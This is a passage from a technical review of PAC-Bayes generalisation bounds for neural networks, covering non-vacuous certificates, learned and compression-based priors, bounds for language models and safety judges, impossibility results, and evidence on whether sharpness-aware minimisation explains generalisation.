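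The bound is harder to apply to deep networks. Their outputs must be twice continuously differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLUs, and J and H must cover all weight vectors of length up to R, not only the trained one. Lemire Paquin and colleagues evaluated the bound on handwritten digits for a network with one hidden layer of smooth units. They replaced the worst values of J and H with the largest ones seen during training, which favours the bound. With the real number of examples, their bound and an earlier margin bound still both equalled 1. To compare the two, they computed them as if there were between 6 billion and 100 billion examples. At a learning rate of 0.01, their bound grew with the width of the hidden layer to the power 0.27 and the margin bound to the power 0.76, while the test error hardly changed.

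## When the bounds are informative for neural networks

Bounds with a worst-case term over a Euclidean ball or a Fisher ellipsoid are vacuous for networks of realistic size. Ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds instead use the average loss under the noise. Since 2017, researchers have computed bounds of this kind for trained networks with values below the error rate of random guessing, and a few are close to the test error.

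Suppose a classifier with C equally common classes makes no training errors. The kl form of the theorem then bounds its error rate by 1 − exp(−b), where b is KL(Q‖P) plus a small logarithmic term, all divided by n. Guessing has an error rate of 1 − 1/C, so the bound is better than guessing exactly when b is below log C, which is 0.69 nats per training example for two classes and 2.3 for ten. Since log C is also the information in one label, the bound is informative roughly when KL(Q‖P) is less than the total information in the training labels. A network that has memorised random labels can't meet this condition, except with probability at most δ, because its true error rate is no better than guessing and the bound would be false.

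### Noise fitted to the flat directions

Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, into a two-class problem by separating the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They trained ordinary networks on 55,000 images. Starting from the trained weights, they then ran gradient descent on the PAC-Bayes bound itself, adjusting the centre of the posterior and a separate noise scale for each weight. They centred the prior on the random initialisation. With separate noise scales, the Gaussian formula for KL(Q‖P) is a sum over the weights. A weight that hardly affects the predictions can keep the prior's noise scale and return to its initial value, in which case it adds nothing to the sum. A weight that tolerates only a tenth of the prior's noise scale adds at least 1.8 nats.

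| Network | Weights | KL(Q‖P) in nats | Bound | Test error with noise | Test error of the original network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| One layer of 1,200 units | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Two layers of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| One layer of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 1.352 | 0.503 | 0.508 |

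The first network's divergence is 5,144 nats, which at 1.8 nats per weight corresponds to about 2,800 of its 471,000 weights. A network with five times as many weights has a divergence only two thirds larger. With random labels, the divergence rises to 3.7 nats per image, far above the 0.69 nats (ln 2) that a binary label can carry at most, and the bound is vacuous, as it should be.

These bounds are about five times the noisy network's test error. Optimising the bound also roughly doubled the test error, so the bounds apply to a worse network than the one Dziugaite and Roy started from. The original weights stayed well within the range of the noise around the new centre, which suggests that ordinary training had already found a fairly flat region.

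### A prior learned from part of the data

Most of the divergence comes from the distance between a random initialisation and a trained network. A prior centred on a network that has already learned the task would be much closer to the trained network. The theorem allows this as long as the prior does not depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

One way to choose P is to split the training set into two parts, A and B, train a network on A, and centre P on that network. Given A, P is fixed and the examples in B are still independent draws from D, so the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of B, for any A. The posterior may depend on both parts, because the theorem covers every Q, but the empirical loss in the bound must be computed on B alone, and n is the size of B.

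In the earlier example with σ = 0.01 and weights at distance 1 from the prior mean, the divergence was 5,000 nats and the complexity term 0.224. If training on half of the 50,000 images brought the prior mean to within 0.1 of the final weights, the divergence would fall to 50 nats. The complexity term would then be 0.036, even though n is half as large.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020) compared random and learned priors on ten-class MNIST in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, where "risk certificate" means a computed bound. The results below are for a small convolutional network. In two of the four runs, they gave the divergence much less weight in the training objective so that the posterior could move further from the prior.

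| Prior | Weight on the divergence | Error of the prior's mean | KL(Q‖P)/n | Certificate | Test error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | Full | 0.948 | 0.1039 | 0.217 | 0.051 |
| Random initialisation | Reduced | 0.948 | 0.2174 | 0.282 | 0.031 |
| Learned | Full | 0.0104 | 0.0001 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 |
| Learned | Reduced | 0.0104 | 0.0104 | 0.0296 | 0.0101 |

The learned prior cuts the certificate from 22% to 1.6%, against a test error of 1.0%. But the network at the centre of that prior already has a test error of 1.04%, the same as the posterior's, so almost all of the learning took place before the bound was used. When the posterior had more freedom, the certificate nearly doubled and the test error fell by 0.03 percentage points, or three images out of 10,000.

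The random prior gives a much looser certificate, but a different kind of evidence. Its centre misclassifies 95% of the images, so the divergence accounts for everything the final predictor has learned about digits.

In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy tried to avoid splitting the data by training the prior's mean on the whole training set with a noisy algorithm whose output reveals little about any single example. They added a correction to the bound for using the data twice. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues point out that the privacy guarantee behind this correction applied only in the limit of long training. Dziugaite and Roy's best bound was 21%, for a predictor with a test error of 12%.

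Learned priors are also useful beyond MNIST. *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2021) reports consistently tight certificates on six datasets and finds that regularising the prior during its training is important. On CIFAR-10, with much deeper networks, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report a certificate of 18% for a test error of 14.6%.

### What a held-out test set would give

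The data in part B never influenced the prior, so one could simply use them as a test set. For a single fixed predictor and m held-out examples, a Chernoff bound gives

kl(error on the held-out examples ‖ L_D) ≤ log(1/δ)/m,

with no divergence and no log n. If the observed error rates are the same, this is exactly as tight as the PAC-Bayes bound when

m = n·log(1/δ) / (KL(Q‖P) + log(2√n/δ)).

For Dziugaite and Roy's smallest network and δ = 0.05, m is 32, so a test on 32 held-out images would have been as informative about the error rate as their bound from 55,000 training images. They acknowledge that their bound is looser than the bounds from their held-out data, which were around 3%.

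With a learned prior, the PAC-Bayes bound is closer to the test-set bound but still looser. Its right side is larger than log(1/δ)/n even if the divergence is zero, so testing the prior's mean on part B gives a tighter bound unless the posterior makes clearly fewer errors than the prior. In the MNIST experiment, the posterior did not make clearly fewer errors. The prior's mean made 104 errors on the 10,000 test images, which gives a bound of 1.3% at 95% confidence, against the certificate's 1.55%. On CIFAR-10, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues left 15,000 or 25,000 images for the bound. A predictor with an error rate of 14.6% on 15,000 held-out images would get a Hoeffding bound of 15.6%, compared with their certificate of 18%.

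PAC-Bayes bounds have two advantages that these numbers don't reflect. The final predictor can train on all the data, which matters when labels are scarce. The bounds also hold for all posteriors at once, so one can compare any number of training runs without invalidating the guarantee. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 networks with different settings on a tenth of MNIST and found that the certificate and the test error rose and fell together, so they chose their later settings by certificate. A test set can also be used to compare runs, and this loosens its bound only modestly, since picking the best of 600 predictors adds log(600), or 6.4 nats, to log(1/δ).

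The stronger reason for computing such bounds is that they can help explain generalisation. A test set shows that a network generalises, but a small divergence from a data-free prior gives a reason why. A certificate therefore explains very little if all the learning happened in training the prior.

### Counting bits instead of measuring distance

A short description of a network also makes the divergence small. Suppose Q puts all its weight on one network h that some fixed code describes in ℓ bits. If the prior gives each network a probability of at least 2 to the power −ℓ, then

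KL(Q‖P) ≤ ℓ·log 2,

which is 5.5 nats per byte. Such a prior exists whenever no codeword is the beginning of another, because the probabilities then add up to at most 1. This is the weighted union bound again, with shorter networks getting a larger share of δ.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this to networks that they compressed after training. For a network with 431,000 weights trained on MNIST, they removed all but 1.5% of the weights and rounded the rest to a codebook of 16 values. The compressed network took up 8.1 kibibytes.

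They then added Gaussian noise to the remaining weights, which shortened the description. The description of a noisy weight doesn't have to specify one codebook value exactly, because several neighbouring values would give nearly the same distribution. They therefore used a mixture of Gaussians centred on the codebook values as the prior. The noise reduced the effective size by 1.9 kibibytes, to 6.2. That is about 35,000 nats, or 0.59 per image, and 1 − exp(−0.59) is 0.45, close to the reported bound of 46%.

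Zhou and colleagues obtained a bound of 96.5% on the ImageNet error rate of a compressed MobileNet, a network designed for phones. Its effective size was 350 kibibytes, or about 1.7 nats for each of the 1.2 million training images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing is wrong 99.9% of the time and the bound is non-vacuous. But it is loose, since the compressed network was right on about 60% of validation images before they added the noise. By the formula above, the bound is as informative as about two held-out images. They describe their bounds as far from tight, and estimate that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would need to fit into about 30 kibibytes to get a sharp bound.

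Sanae Lotfi and colleagues found much shorter descriptions by restricting training to a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights, rather than compressing a finished network. A few hundred or a few thousand numbers then determine the whole network, and these numbers are rounded and encoded. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) argues that compression alone is enough to explain many generalisation properties of neural networks. With priors that do not depend on the data, the bounds were 11.6% on MNIST, from a description of 0.4 kilobytes, and 58.2% on CIFAR-10, from 1.2 kilobytes, so the argument is convincing for MNIST and much less so for CIFAR-10. Learning the prior from part of the data lowered the two bounds to 1.4% and 16.6%, and gave 40.9% on ImageNet. The comparison with a test set also applies to these bounds with learned priors.

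### Language models

For a language model, the natural independent example is a document, and the loss is the average number of bits the model uses per token (a word or piece of a word). *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the first such bounds that beat guessing. It uses SubLoRA, which builds on LoRA. LoRA keeps the initial weights and learns only a low-rank update (a product of two thin matrices) to each weight matrix, and SubLoRA also confines the entries of the thin matrices to a random subspace. Both restrictions were necessary, as LoRA alone gave a vacuous bound on the error rate for predicting the next token.

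Such severe compression is needed because n counts documents. A million documents of 1,000 tokens each give a million data points, or a billion if each token counts as one. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) counts tokens, which allows milder compression and therefore larger models. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the theorem for independent examples does not apply to them directly.

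The tightest certificates for language models so far are for a narrower task, in which a model called a judge labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tune existing safety models with up to 8 billion weights on labelled examples. They build the prior around the existing model, so the divergence depends only on the length of the update.

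Their method, LoRA-GT, makes this update very short. In its smallest form, each layer of the network has one trainable number that sets the size of a fixed random change to the layer's weights. Lamb and colleagues round each number to two bits and use one 16-bit scale for all layers. A model with 32 layers then needs 80 bits, compared with 576 if each layer had its own scale. Including the code for its length, the update takes about 63 nats, plus a little for the random seed and the choice of settings.

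The table shows their results for one judge, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion weights, on four safety datasets. The ordinary LoRA column gives the error of the best LoRA update, for which the PAC-Bayes bound was always 1. Lamb and colleagues picked this update by its test error, which makes the reported error slightly too low. The last column gives the Chernoff bound for that update at 95% confidence with a tenth of the examples held out, assuming that its error on them equals the test error and that training on only the other nine tenths does not make it worse.

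| Dataset | Examples | LoRA-GT bound | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error | LoRA bound from a 10% test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.360 | 0.158 | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.265 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.178 | 0.151 | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.141 | 0.146 |

The LoRA-GT certificates are non-vacuous even with 792 examples, and on BeaverTails the certificate is within one point of the test error. But in all four cases, using a held-out test set gives a better judge and a better guarantee.

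In their own comparison, Lamb and colleagues use compressed updates for both bounds. The PAC-Bayes bound was tighter when the held-out set was very small. The test-set bound became tighter at about 10% held out on the two smallest datasets and about 1% on Aegis, while on BeaverTails the two stayed within 0.03 of each other. They argue that a test set doesn't explain why a judge generalises, whereas their certificates depend on the length of the update. This is a fair point, but the certificates help explain only the update, not the original model, which contributes most of the ability.

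These certificates are also valid only if the original model was not trained on the examples used to compute the bound. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of the datasets being in its training data. If some of them were, the prior would depend on the sample and the guarantee would fail. A test set drawn from the same public data would have the same problem.

### Certifying one network through another

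The bounds above apply to a noisy, compressed or retrained network, but people usually want a guarantee for the network they already have. Bazinet and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, for which a tight bound is available. If the two networks predict different labels on a fraction d of new inputs, their error rates differ by at most d. Estimating d requires fresh inputs, but they don't need labels.

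They applied this to a convolutional network with 0.50% test error on MNIST and a ResNet-18 with 5.84% on CIFAR-10. For the PAC-Bayes surrogates, they trained the prior on part of the data (60% or 70% for CIFAR-10). The posterior then stayed close to the prior, with divergences of 4.7 nats on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. The bounds were 2.3% and 14.0% for the surrogates, and 4.8% and 28.1% for the original networks. A norm-based bound for the same ResNet-18 exceeded 10²¹%.

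Bazinet and colleagues got lower bounds with an even simpler surrogate, a network trained on a random subset of the data, whose error they bounded by testing it on the rest. The resulting bounds were 1.8% for the MNIST network and 17.4% for the ResNet-18, the lowest in their comparison. The surrogate is unnecessary when the fresh inputs have labels, because the original network can be tested on them directly. The CIFAR-10 experiment used about 9,000 images to measure disagreement, and testing the ResNet-18 on that many labelled images would give a bound of about 6.6% at the same 99% confidence level. So the method is useful mainly when there are many unlabelled data but few labels. For cross-entropy, their theorem needs labelled held-out data, so one could apply a test-set bound to the original network instead.

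Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates, with updates of about 2 kilobytes, learned to imitate the originals on unlabelled reviews. Under a Huber loss with a maximum of 0.18, DistilBERT's bound was 0.059 for a test loss of 0.012, and GPT-2's was 0.152 for a test loss of 0.010. If this loss is the Huber function of one minus the probability of the right class, a model that always gives both classes 50% scores 0.08, so only the DistilBERT bound is informative.

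Reinforcement learning is a more natural source of fresh data, because one can run a trained policy again. In their work on actor-critic methods, Tasdighi and colleagues collect evaluation episodes this way, split them into portions, and use the distribution learned from each portion as the prior for the next. The policy was not trained on these episodes, so the certificates give little information about its training.

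*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* studies small transformers that learn functions of a bit string. Each function is a sum of parities, where a parity is whether the number of ones in a given subset of the bits is even. The proof builds such a transformer by hand and bounds its norm and the trace of its Hessian, instead of computing the divergence of a trained network. It then assumes that training finds weights with a smaller norm and Hessian trace. In the experiments, both were about a hundred times smaller in trained networks, which supports the assumption.

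For strings of 20 bits and ten parities of two bits each, the resulting bound is non-vacuous with 8,192 training examples. This figure relies on an estimate of how the curvature changes under noise, measured on the hand-built network. The fully proved version needs about 2 billion examples to be non-vacuous, far more than the roughly one million possible strings of 20 bits.

### A certificate with a KL ball

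None of the certificates in this section has a worst-case term over a KL ball. Kim and colleagues and Ye and colleagues prove bounds with such a term, but they use these bounds to motivate training methods and do not report their numerical values for any network.

We can still work out what such a term would do to an existing certificate. The smallest network of Dziugaite and Roy has a training error of 0.028 under noise, and b is about 0.094. For the KL ball of weight distributions within 0.1 nats of their posterior, the all-or-nothing case from the section on these balls limits the worst expected training error to 0.128. Inverting kl at 0.128 with the same b raises the bound from 0.161 to 0.31.

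This bound with a KL-ball worst-case term is valid, and it is non-vacuous because guessing has an error rate of 0.5. It is also nearly twice as loose as the bound without the term. With a more realistic standard deviation of 0.005 between draws, the worst case would be about 0.030 and the bound about 0.165. A small KL ball therefore need not make a bound vacuous, but the bound is informative only because the divergence is small.

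### What the impossibility results rule out

PAC-Bayes bounds can be uninformative even for problems that are easy to learn. One such problem is finding a threshold on a line that separates negative from positive points. With 1,000 examples, any learner that puts the threshold between the two classes has an error rate below 0.4% with 95% confidence. Yet *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) proves that for every algorithm that learns this task, there is a distribution of points for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large. There are infinitely many possible thresholds at every scale, and no fixed prior can give all of them enough probability.

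The result is less of an obstacle in practice than in proofs. If the points have 32-bit coordinates, there are about 4 billion different thresholds. A uniform prior over them keeps the divergence below 22.2 nats, so with 1,000 examples and no training errors the bound is 2.9%, which is about eight times the direct bound but still informative. The theorem also concerns only priors fixed before seeing any data, so learning a threshold from half the examples and testing it on the other half avoids the problem. The result does show that a vacuous PAC-Bayes bound is not evidence that a network generalises badly.

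A broader limit applies to all bounds computed from the training set and the trained network. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the network is large enough to fit any labels, no such bound can be close to the population loss for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

Suppose nature has labelled each of a billion images by a coin flip, and a network can represent every possible labelling. One learner returns a random labelling among those that fit its 50,000 training images. Another has the true labelling built in and always returns it. The training set and the returned function are statistically identical in the two cases, because both consist of a random function and 50,000 images labelled in agreement with it. But the first learner is wrong on half of all new images and the second is never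 wrong. A valid bound that depends only on the training set and the returned function must be about one half for the first learner, so it must also be about one half for the second.

Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that take the learning algorithm into account. For these, they prove that if an algorithm does well on certain distributions, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions.

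These theorems are consistent with the certificates above, which are not meant to be tight everywhere. A prior favours some functions over others, and the bound is tight only when training ends at a function that the prior favours. This condition is partly met for digits with a prior around a random initialisation, and almost completely met for a safety judge with a prior around an existing safety model. The theorems do rule out a formula, whether based on sharpness, norms or compressed size, that gives an accurate error rate for any network on any data. They do not apply to estimates from held-out data, which were not available to the learner. In the example with the two learners, 20 new images would be enough to tell them apart.

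## Whether the worst-case term explains or improves generalisation

The SAM and Fisher SAM bounds are vacuous for real networks, but a bound that greatly overstates the error can still rise and fall with it, and so point to a quantity that matters for generalisation. Two claims need separate evidence: that training against the worst-case term lowers the test error, and that it does so for the reason the bound gives, which is that a network with low loss throughout a neighbourhood of its weights must have low population loss.

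### Test accuracy with SAM

Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on several image classifiers, running each experiment five times. Because a SAM update needs two gradients, they also trained each SGD network for twice as many epochs (passes through the data) and used the better of the two SGD results. Later papers repeated the comparison for one of the networks, WideResNet-28-10. Among them, *Rényi Sharpness* (Zhang, Sun and Liu, 2025) used five runs per method and *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

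| Comparison | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-10, Fisher SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM | CIFAR-100, Fisher SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foret and colleagues | 96.5 | 97.3 | – | 81.2 | 83.5 | – |
| Kim and colleagues | 97.12 | 97.56 | 97.89 | 83.47 | 85.60 | 85.60 |
| Zhang, Sun and Liu | 96.36 | 96.95 | 96.96 | 81.47 | 83.55 | 83.48 |
| Wang and colleagues | 96.36 | 97.27 | – | 81.55 | 83.42 | – |

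SAM improves accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, removing 15% to 25% of the errors, and by 1.9 to 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Sun and Liu trained all methods for the same number of epochs, so SAM used about twice as much computation as SGD. The extra computation probably matters little, because Foret and colleagues found that extra epochs rarely helped SGD.

On ImageNet, Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for up to 400 epochs and reached a best error rate of 20.9% with SAM and 22.3% with SGD. For a ResNet-101, the best rates were 19.0% with SAM and 20.9% with SGD, but SGD overfitted at 400 epochs and its error rose to 22.3%. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gain for the ResNet-50, from 76.02% to 76.70% accuracy. The gain also shrinks when training starts from strong pretrained weights. Fine-tuning a large EfficientNet on ImageNet with SAM instead of SGD lowered the error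 only from 11.8% to 11.39%.

SAM's most striking results come from training with wrong labels. Foret and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 with 80% of the labels corrupted and got 26.2% accuracy with SGD and 77.9% with SAM. Kim and colleagues tested the same type of network at the same noise rate and got 66.3% with SGD and 74.3% with SAM. SAM's advantage falls from 52 points to 8, mostly because the SGD baseline is so much better, so the larger gap reflects the baseline's training recipe as much as it reflects SAM.

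SAM also has a radius to tune. To show that tuning is not essential, Foret and colleagues list CIFAR results for their default radius of 0.05. For the WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, these are identical to the tuned results in all six settings, although the paper gives the tuned radius as 0.1, so they are no help in judging the effect of tuning. The PyramidNet results are more informative. Its CIFAR-100 error with basic data augmentation was 19.7% with SGD, 15.4% with SAM at 0.05 and 14.6% with SAM at the tuned radius of 0.2, so SAM kept most of its gain without tuning. With noisy labels the radius matters much more. At 80% noise, doubling it from 0.05 to 0.1 raised the validation error of one SAM variant from 21.0% to 56.1%. (The paper labels these numbers as accuracies, but the radii it selects are the ones with the lowest values.)

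### Fisher SAM's additional gain

Kim and colleagues report that Fisher SAM consistently outperformed SAM on CIFAR, although the two tied with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, they trained a pretrained vision transformer with 81.94% accuracy for three more epochs. Its accuracy rose to 81.97% with SGD, 81.99% with SAM and 82.17% with Fisher SAM. The difference between SAM and Fisher SAM is 90 of the 50,000 validation images.

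Kim and colleagues tuned Fisher SAM's two settings by grid search but ran SAM with the radii from the earlier papers, which favoured Fisher SAM. Some of the difference may come from the radius alone, because the practical version of Fisher SAM takes nearly the same step as SAM when gradients are small. On CIFAR-10, Fisher SAM beat SAM by 0.33 points on a WideResNet-28-10, with a radius of 0.1 against SAM's 0.05. On CIFAR-100, where both used 0.1, they tied. Fisher SAM's largest win, 86.93% accuracy against 85.19% for a PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, came with a radius ten times as large as SAM's. The radius cannot be the whole explanation, because Fisher SAM also led by about 0.4 points for two small ResNets on CIFAR-100 at equal radii.

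Unlike SAM's advantage over SGD, Fisher SAM's advantage over SAM has not held up across research groups. On the five combinations of network and dataset with results for both methods in both papers, Fisher SAM's average lead was 0.27 points in the paper by Kim and colleagues and 0.03 in the replication by Zhang, Sun and Liu. On the harder TinyImageNet dataset, Zhang, Sun and Liu found a lead of 0.5 points, but the standard error on each of the two accuracies was more than 0.6.

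### Random noise against the worst direction

The inequality in the SAM proof that averages the loss over random weight perturbations is tighter than the final theorem, which uses the maximum loss. In Foret and colleagues' experiment with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, SAM's perturbations along the gradient gave higher test accuracy than random perturbations of a fixed Euclidean length. This suggests that a tighter bound does not necessarily make a better training objective.

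But a random perturbation raises the loss far less than the worst perturbation of the same length, because it spreads over millions of mostly flat directions. Training with such weak noise is almost the same as ordinary training, so a fair test would make the noise long enough to raise the loss by a comparable amount. Noise can also flatten a network. The noise-based method of Zhang, Li and Ju reached a lower Hessian trace than SAM did.

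Other experiments by Foret and colleagues suggest that getting closer to the true worst case helps little. Taking five ascent steps per update instead of one did not change the error on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the estimated rise in the training error within the ball went from 0.82 with one step to 2.82 with five, while the test error fell only from 16.72% to 16.60%. They also trained a network with the full gradient of SAM's objective, including the second-order terms that the standard algorithm drops, and its test error was higher than that of a network trained without those terms. If SAM worked because it lowers the worst-case loss, minimising that loss more accurately should have helped.

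### A separate worst case for each small group

SAM also works better when it departs further from the theorem's single perturbation for the whole training set. Large-scale training splits each batch across several processors, and each processor computes its own perturbation from its own m examples. Foret and colleagues call sharpness measured this way m-sharpness. When they trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different values of m, smaller values tended to give better test accuracy. With smaller m, m-sharpness also predicted the generalisation gap better.

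The theorem does not explain why a small m would improve generalisation, since its bound becomes looser as m shrinks. Kim and colleagues left m-sharpness out of their experiments because they considered it theoretically less justified. Andriushchenko and Flammarion call the justifications based on the PAC-Bayes bound and flat minima "incomplete", and identify worst-case perturbations with a small m as the crucial ingredient of SAM.

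A case with two training examples shows what small groups change. Suppose that increasing some weight raises the loss on one example and lowers it equally fast on the other. The average slope is zero, so to first order a single perturbation for both leaves the average loss unchanged. If each example has its own perturbation, both losses rise by ρ times the slope. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, give a general formula for this effect. Suppose the gradient over the full training set is zero, and the gradients of single examples have a root-mean-square length of G. Then the average gradient of m randomly chosen examples has a root-mean-square length of

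G·√( (n − m)/(m(n − 1)) ).

For 50,000 examples, this is G at m = 1, 0.25G at m = 16, 0.088G at m = 128, and zero for the whole training set. The worst-case term over small groups therefore penalises disagreement between examples, which the full-batch term does not do to first order.

PAC-Bayes theory partly answers the m-sharpness objection, but the answer comes from the average inequality. When a network with a single output and the squared loss fits every training example exactly, the Hessian of the loss on one example has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. The worst-case rise in that example's loss is ½ρ² times this trace, and averaging over the examples gives ½ρ²·tr(H), where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. If all examples share one perturbation, the worst-case rise in the average loss is instead ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of H. The average inequality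 depends on ½σ²·tr(H), so SAM with m = 1 penalises the same trace, while full-batch SAM penalises the worst-case rise in the published theorem.

*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimizes Sharpness?* (2022), the workshop version of the paper by Wen and colleagues, proves that stochastic SAM regularises a different kind of sharpness from full-batch SAM, and describes the stochastic kind as the most likely to matter in practice. On this reading, the success of small groups supports the PAC-Bayes account with average sharpness and counts against the worst-case term.

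Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer an explanation that does not use a bound. They study diagonal linear networks, which are linear predictors whose ith coefficient is a product of two weights, u_i·v_i. Many settings of these weights fit the training data exactly, and the training method determines which one the network ends up with. They prove that for a certain class of problems SAM reaches a solution that generalises better than the one gradient descent reaches, and that a smaller m strengthens the effect. The explanation has been worked out only for this very simple kind of network, although in experiments, fine-tuning conventionally trained non-linear networks with SAM also improved their generalisation significantly.

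### Sharpness as a predictor across networks

If the worst-case term explains generalisation, networks with a low worst-case loss should tend to have a low test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* by training over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and comparing more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap. A sharpness measure had the highest correlation, a result that Foret and colleagues cite as a motivation for SAM.

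Average correlations can hide failures, however. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) counts how often a measure wrongly predicts whether the generalisation gap will grow or shrink, and judges the measure by its worst performance over many experimental settings. By this standard, no measure did better than chance. The standard is severe, since one bad setting is enough to fail it. The detailed results are more favourable to theory. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. All of them had trouble with changes in width and depth, but some PAC-Bayes measures predicted these effects well in a large fraction of the settings. For changes in the learning rate, measures based on the size of the weights did best.

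Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) object in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* that the earlier evidence came from small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, from a weak one, that the flattest networks generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. One of their tests used 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, trained from scratch on ImageNet with different amounts of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout.

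One study measured the worst-case sharpness used in adaptive SAM, computed on groups of 256 examples. The rank correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. The study also fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and BERT, a language model, on a text classification task. Overall, sharpness correlated more with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. In several cases the sharper networks did better on data from a different distribution.

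These results are hard to blame on a bad choice of measure. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the measurements with normalised outputs, because scaling up the outputs of a network that fits its training data reduces both the cross-entropy and its sharpness without changing any predicted label. The correlation did not improve. A better defence of the worst-case term is that the bound never implied the strong hypothesis. The bound contains a complexity term as well as a sharpness term, and it only limits the population loss from above. Heavier augmentation can improve a network without changing either term much. But this defence also weakens the case for the worst-case term, because a quantity that need not vary with the test error cannot explain why one network does better than another.

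Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, show that even the weak hypothesis can fail. They study ReLU networks with two layers and find three situations, depending on the architecture and the data distribution:

- In some cases, flatness provably implies good generalisation.
- In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and training methods that minimise sharpness fail as well.
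- In a third group, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, but the training methods still find ones that generalise well.

The third situation is the hardest to reconcile with the bound's explanation. Something other than sharpness must distinguish the flat networks that generalise well from those that don't, and the training method must favour the former because of it. This doesn't contradict the PAC-Bayes theorem, since a flat network can still be far from the prior and have a large complexity term.

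A measure faithful to the theory would therefore combine flatness with the distance from the prior. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, propose an index that sums ‖W‖·√tr(H) over the layers, where W is a layer's weight matrix. The same sum appears in the bound that uses a separate noise scale for each layer, if the prior is centred on zero. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves the index of a ReLU network unchanged, because the norm and the square root of the trace change by opposite factors. Xu and Zhang report a strong correlation between the index and the generalisation gap for networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. The index contains the average rise and no maximum, so this correlation is also evidence for the average form of the bound.

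### Newer sharpness measures

Zhang, Sun and Liu argue that what matters for generalisation is how evenly the curvature is spread. They divide each eigenvalue λ_i of a layer's Hessian by the trace to get a share p_i, and compute the Rényi entropy

H_α = (1/(1 − α))·log Σ p_i^α,

where the order α is a positive number other than 1. The Rényi sharpness is −H_α. If 1,000 directions are equally curved and the rest are flat, the entropy is log(1,000), or 6.9, for every α. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of tr(H)/λ_max, the effective number of curved directions that determines the ratio of worst case to average.

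The experiments used ResNets and a small vision transformer, trained on three image datasets with different learning rates, optimisers and amounts of weight decay. Rényi sharpness had a stronger rank correlation with the generalisation gap than the Hessian trace or the sharpness measures of SAM and adaptive SAM. The comparison somewhat favours Rényi sharpness because the plots show the order α with the highest correlation for each layer, though the experiments also covered 13 radii for each of the two SAM measures.

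Even taken at face value, this correlation does not support the worst-case term, because multiplying every eigenvalue by 100 makes the worst-case rise in a small ball 100 times larger but leaves the shares p_i and the Rényi sharpness unchanged. Zhang, Sun and Liu also derive PAC-Bayes bounds from their measure, and in one of them −½H_α appears inside the square root next to a constant. The entropy of a layer with a million weights lies between 0 and 13.8 nats, so this term can change the numerator by at most 6.9 nats, which is negligible beside a divergence of thousands of nats. The direction of its effect is also doubtful. The posterior in this bound is uniform on an ellipsoid whose volume, for a given trace, is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal, so with a prior fixed in advance an even spectrum gives the largest divergence.

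Tan and colleagues measure how sharpness changes when training continues. Starting from a trained network, they take a few SAM steps on small random batches and record the squared sharpness of the loss on each batch, divided by the loss. Their measure, directional sharpness, is the standard deviation of the logarithms of these values. They evaluate it on 1,152 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, covering four architectures, four optimisers and various training settings.

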